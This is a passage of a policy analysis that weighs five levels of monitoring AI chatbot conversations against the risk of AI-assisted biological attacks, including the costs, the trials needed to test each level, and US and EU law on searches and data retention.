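At Level 1 (automated blocking), 200 of the 400 use a monitored model, and the software detects 120 of them. Half of these get round the block by rewording their requests. Of the 60 who can't, 36 give up and 24 switch to an open-weight model.

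At Level 2 (human review), staff read the flagged conversations of the 60 people who got round the block, recognise 30 of them and ban them. Half of those banned come back under new accounts. Of the other 15, nine give up and six switch.

At Level 3 (retention and identity), the provider keeps out the 15 attackers who would have come back, and 9 of them give up. Stored conversations also let the provider recognise 20 of the 80 attackers the software never flagged, and 12 of those give up.

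If reviewers also recognised half of the 24 attackers who were blocked at Level 1 and then switched, the provider now knows of 32 attackers who are still active elsewhere. At Level 4 (reporting), it tells the police about all 32, and the police stop one in ten, or about three.

Level 5 (state access) extends monitoring to people who use other online services. Suppose that 80 of the remaining 200 attackers use services that don't monitor, and 120 run open-weight models that can't be scanned under any law. Applying the first four levels to those 80 would stop about 28 of them.

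The table compares these results with the reduction each level needs, using the middle estimates of burden: $2, $1.80, $12, $1.70 and $46 per user a year. Righetti's range for the extra harm is $10 billion to $1 trillion.

| Level | Risk removed in the example | Needed if harm is $10 billion | Needed if harm is $100 billion | Needed if harm is $1 trillion | Most important unknown besides the harm |
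|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Automated blocking | 9% | 20%: fails | 2%: passes | 0.2%: passes | How soon open-weight models give the same help |
| 2. Human review | 2.25% | 18%: fails | 1.8%: just passes | 0.18%: passes | How many disguised attackers reviewers recognise |
| 3. Retention and identity | 5.25% | 120%: impossible | 12%: fails | 1.2%: passes | The price users put on privacy |
| 4. Reporting | 0.8% | 17%: fails | 1.7%: fails | 0.17%: passes | How often the police can stop a real attacker |
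| 5. State access | 7% | 460%: impossible | 46%: fails | 4.6%: passes | Whether a narrower law would do as well |

The size of the harm matters more than anything else in the table. No level passes at $10 billion and every level passes at $1 trillion, so people who agree about detectors, police and privacy can still reach opposite conclusions. At the reviewers' figure of $50 billion, automated blocking passes but human review doesn't. If closed weights and DNA screening worked as well as the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected, they would reduce a harm of $100 billion to roughly $10 billion.

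The example assumes that monitored models keep their lead all year, which favors monitoring. If open-weight models caught up after three months and monitoring prevented nothing afterwards, each level would remove only a quarter as much risk. Automated blocking would still narrowly pass at $100 billion, with a reduction of 2.25% against the 2% it needs, but human review would fail.

### Evidence for each level

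Automated blocking needs the least evidence, because it burdens people little and a provider can switch it off in a day. The evidence should show that the model gives dangerous help that people can't get elsewhere. A trial with a harmless stand-in virus could test for this, using Righetti's threshold of a ten-point rise in science graduates' laboratory success. One group should have only the internet, another the best open-weight model, and the third the closed model. If the two groups with models do equally well, blocking the closed model protects hardly anyone. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 15%, the trial needs about 140 people per group, or 420 in all, compared with 153 in the trial by Hong and colleagues.

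The best test of human review is to plant cases. An outside auditor could hire virologists to run accounts for several weeks and disguise a dangerous project as ordinary research, without telling the reviewers. In the example, reviewers have to recognise at least 40% of the attackers who get past the software for this level to break even at $100 billion. If they caught 50 of 100 planted cases, the true rate would probably lie between 40% and 60%, which just meets that requirement. Auditors should also check a random sample of bans. If they checked 1,000 and found no mistakes, they could be fairly confident that fewer than 0.3% of all bans were wrong. Hired virologists may be better or worse at hiding than real attackers, so a good result is weaker evidence than a bad one.

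Storing everyone's conversations under verified names fails by a wide margin at $100 billion. To pass, the stored records would have to expose about 65 of the 80 attackers whom the software never flagged, rather than 20. A provider could test this by running its detector twice on the same planted projects, once with the whole history and once with each session alone. It should also measure how many users leave when it introduces identity checks and what payment the others would accept, because this level would pass at the low estimate of the burden, $2 per user.

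Narrower identity checks do much better. Suppose again that 10 million users ask detailed questions about virology and that 80% of attackers are among them. Checking only those users would cost $120 million a year, at $12 each, and might keep four-fifths of the benefit, removing 4.2% of the harm. To justify their cost, the checks would need to remove only 0.12% of a $100 billion harm, or 1.2% of a $10 billion harm. At $100 billion, the benefit would exceed the cost even if the burden on each of these users were ten times as high.

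Confirmed cases are the evidence needed to justify reporting. For each referral about biology, the police should tell the provider whether they found materials or other signs of a real project, whether they already knew the person, and what they did. To justify reporting in the example, the police would have to stop about one in five of the attackers they heard about, twice the assumed rate. There may be no real cases for years, so the evidence would have to come from exercises in the meantime. A provider could send an invented report to a specialist police unit that had agreed to take part, and see whether its officers asked the right questions. Reporting doesn't depend on identity checks for everyone. Without Level 3, the provider in the example would know of 33 active attackers instead of 32, because the total would include banned users who came back.

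State access passes only at $1 trillion, and even that result is misleading. A law that merely required the other services to block and review requests would stop 18 of the 28 attackers, and identity checks and reporting would account for the other ten. Stopping these 28 doesn't require letting officials look anyone up without suspicion, the power that defines Level 5. To justify that power, a government would have to show that its officials can find attackers whom trained reviewers miss, perhaps by combining conversations with purchase records. The American telephone programme uncovered no plots. The $46 figure also leaves out the chance that the system helps a government make itself impossible to remove.

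### When to test before acting

A trial is worth paying for only if its result could change the decision. To see how much it could be worth, suppose the annual harm has a 30% chance of being $10 billion, a 60% chance of being $100 billion and a 10% chance of being $1 trillion.

Universal retention and identity checks cost $12 billion a year and remove 5.25% of the harm. Their net effect is a loss of about $11.5 billion a year in the first case and $6.75 billion in the second, and a gain of $40.5 billion in the third, the $1 trillion case. On average they lose $3.4 billion a year, so a government that had to decide today should not adopt them. If it could find out the true harm first, it would adopt them only in the third case and gain an average of about $4 billion a year. A study that correctly identified the third case 80% of the time, and wrongly indicated it 10% of the time in the other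 two, would still be worth about $2.5 billion a year, far more than any laboratory trial is likely to cost.

Automated blocking, by contrast, should start now, and the provider should run the tests while the system operates. Blocking loses $1.1 billion a year if the harm is $10 billion, but on average it gains $12.7 billion. Knowing the true harm would save only about $330 million a year on average, because the provider would not block if the harm were $10 billion. Waiting a year to find out would cost nearly 40 times as much.

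A provider can loosen a classifier that blocks too much, but can't take back a leaked database of named conversations. This difference is another reason to test Level 3 first, even if its expected gain were slightly positive.

Laboratory trials can't resolve all the uncertainty about harm. Righetti thinks they could help with two of his six parameters, success in the laboratory and success in the practical steps of an attack. He gives a low rating to the public evidence on how many people would try, and says that national security agencies may have private data on this. Willingness to try accounts for nearly half of the increase in his main scenario, so a careful release of what those agencies know could be more useful than another trial.

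### What American law allows

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches by the government, but it doesn't restrict private companies. Under the private search doctrine, a provider can search its own system for its own reasons and give what it finds to the police, all without a warrant. Federal law does limit how providers may read communications, but de Mello Barreto lists broad exceptions for consent, ordinary business and emergencies. Levels 1 and 2, and voluntary reporting, are therefore fairly safe legally. Consent is the weakest part of the legal case, because providers usually obtain it through privacy policies that few people read.

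A company can lose this freedom if the government gets too involved. In *United States v. Rosenow*, a federal appeals court upheld the duty to report child abuse material because providers remained free not to look for it. A law that ordered AI companies to search every conversation for biological threats would remove that choice, and courts might then treat each scan as a government search, which normally requires a warrant. A duty to report would still let companies choose not to search, but a company that dislikes the duty could move its model onto users' own devices, where it would have nothing to report.

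Retention has a partial precedent in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz*, the 1974 case that upheld record-keeping by banks. Besides the need for legal process, de Mello Barreto points to two features that helped the law survive. It covered particular categories of transactions, and the records had a clear link to law enforcement. A law that made providers keep flagged requests about dangerous pathogens would share these features, unlike one that made them keep everything.

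For a long time, the government could also rely on the third-party doctrine, under which people lose constitutional privacy protection for information they voluntarily give to a business. The Supreme Court applied it to bank records in 1976 but refused to apply it to records of where a person's phone had been in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Lower courts have since considered how revealing and comprehensive the data are, and whether people can avoid creating them. AI conversations are highly revealing, since people tell chatbots about their health and their marriages, and they become more comprehensive every year as use grows. The case for protecting them is weakest on avoidability, because a person chooses to type each question, though that matters less as employers build AI into ordinary work.

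A US Supreme Court ruling in June 2026 made this third weakness less important. *Chatrie v. United States*, a robbery case, held that police carry out a search when they obtain a person's location history from Google, even if it covers only two hours. The government argued that users had chosen to turn the service on, but the Court replied that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". It compared the records to emails and documents, which users regard as their own even though a company stores them.

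Solove (2026), in *When Can the Government Get Your Data?*, concludes that *Chatrie* dramatically curtails the third-party doctrine, but the case concerned location, not conversations. Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, advise lawyers to combine *Chatrie* with a 2010 appeals court ruling that the police need a warrant for the content of emails. They think the argument for protecting chats is strong, but no Supreme Court decision has settled the question.

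Some courts have gone the other way. The law firm Paul, Weiss explains that in February 2026 a federal judge in New York found that a defendant had no reasonable expectation of confidentiality in his conversations with Claude, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allows disclosure to others. The ruling was about whether the conversations were confidential legal communications, so it doesn't decide when the police need a warrant. Fallon notes that in 2025 Pennsylvania's highest court denied protection to ordinary Google searches. Both decisions came before *Chatrie*.

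The closest current practice to Level 5 is a reverse search, in which the police ask a company to find everyone who typed a certain thing. CRS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), a briefing by the US Congress's research service, describes what may be the first such warrant for a chatbot. A suspect in a child exploitation case had told an undercover investigator that he had asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. Federal prosecutors used the question to make OpenAI identify him. Probably very few people had asked that question, but a demand for everyone who had asked how to grow influenza would identify thousands of students and researchers.

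The law professor Paul Ohm argues that reverse searches probably violate the Fourth Amendment (Stanford CIS, 2026). One federal appeals court has held that a similar warrant for phone locations was a "general warrant", which the Constitution forbids. The Supreme Court left the question open in *Chatrie*. But Level 5 would give officials access without a warrant or any suspicion, so American courts would probably strike it down unless the Supreme Court changed direction.

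*Chatrie* leaves room for a search without a warrant in an emergency, when there is no time to get one. OpenAI (2026) normally requires a warrant before it hands over conversations, but its policy allows disclosure to prevent death or serious injury. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one. It will also preserve a user's data for 90 days at the authorities' request, and for another 90 if they ask again. Investigators who suspect a particular person of planning an attack can therefore act quickly without a store of everyone's conversations, provided the records still exist when they ask.

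### European limits

European law allows some scanning but limits governments' power to make it compulsory. The Digital Services Act forbids governments from imposing a general monitoring duty on online intermediaries, though it is less clear how far this covers chatbots. The EU's highest court let governments keep airline booking records for only six months. Keeping everyone's AI conversations would reveal more than those records do, so it would be harder to defend.

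The EU's dispute over scanning private messages for child abuse material shows what limits lawmakers may place on mass scanning. The proposed law, which critics call *Chat Control*, originally covered encrypted messages. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), negotiators have provisionally excluded them. In late November they were still discussing whether to limit scanning to specific targets and require a judge's approval. If they require both for a crime with many known victims, it would be hard to justify a law that scanned every AI conversation for a crime with no known victims.

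### Rules for changing level

A provider or government that sets the conditions for each level of monitoring in advance is less likely to overreact after an attack. Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds for AI companies and a shared way to measure them, so that outsiders can check whether a company has crossed one. But they find the evidence too limited to set a numerical threshold for biology.

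The triggers for biological monitoring should therefore be observable. A government might allow identity checks for detailed virology questions if a laboratory trial found that a model raised success by ten points and no open-weight model gave the same help. The checks should end once an open-weight model does give the same help, unless the provider can show that they have another benefit. Open-weight models currently lag by only a few months, so they might catch up long before a national identity system that took two years to build was ready.

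Laws in California and New York define a catastrophic risk partly by its size, as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. Size alone can't serve as a trigger, because a trigger also needs a threshold for how likely the harm is. Companies can also drop triggers they set for themselves. Anterola and colleagues report that an earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy left its threshold for cyberattacks undecided, and that the February 2026 version removed the category. A legal minimum would prevent this while leaving companies free to be stricter.

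An expiry date requires a monitoring programme's supporters to show why it should continue, instead of leaving critics to persuade a government to end a programme whose results may be secret. The usual objection is that emergency powers seldom lapse, because no politician wants to be responsible for the next attack. The EU's temporary permission for message scanning partly supports this objection. It lapsed, but Telecompaper's *EU reinstates ePrivacy derogation to allow online checks for child sexual abuse* reports that governments brought it back until April 2028. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) calls this another temporary measure.

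The American telephone programme is a more encouraging case. Congress had repeatedly renewed the law behind it, but by the 2015 renewal deadline members knew what the programme did and had read an independent board's findings, and they replaced the programme with a narrower one. The deadline forced a vote, and the disclosures and the review gave members a reason to change their minds. An expiry date for AI monitoring should therefore come with an independent review that publishes the results of planted tests, the number of mistaken bans and the outcomes of police reports. The law should also require providers to delete the stored conversations when the power lapses. De Mello Barreto suggests letting people sue if someone misuses their data, which would give users a remedy even if the reviewers became too close to the agency they reviewed.

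Supporters of stronger monitoring can reasonably reply that the first proof of an AI-assisted epidemic could be the epidemic itself. The strength of this argument depends on the measure. In Righetti's main scenario, AI adds about 0.9 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic. If universal identity checks would remove 5.25% of this added risk, delaying them for two years would create a roughly one in 1,000 chance of an epidemic that they would have prevented. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, the expected loss is more than 2,000 lives, or about $21 billion at $8.75 million per life. Two years of the checks would cost users about $24 billion. These sums are close enough that better evidence could change whether the benefits of the checks exceed their cost.

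While waiting during those two years, a provider can still block dangerous requests, have staff review flagged accounts and check the identity of people who want detailed help with virology. A government can also write the rules for stronger measures, test the measures on volunteers and leave them switched off, as Bostrom suggests for surveillance more generally. It should require a court or an independent body to confirm that the trigger has been met, because the officials who run a system are badly placed to judge whether it is needed.
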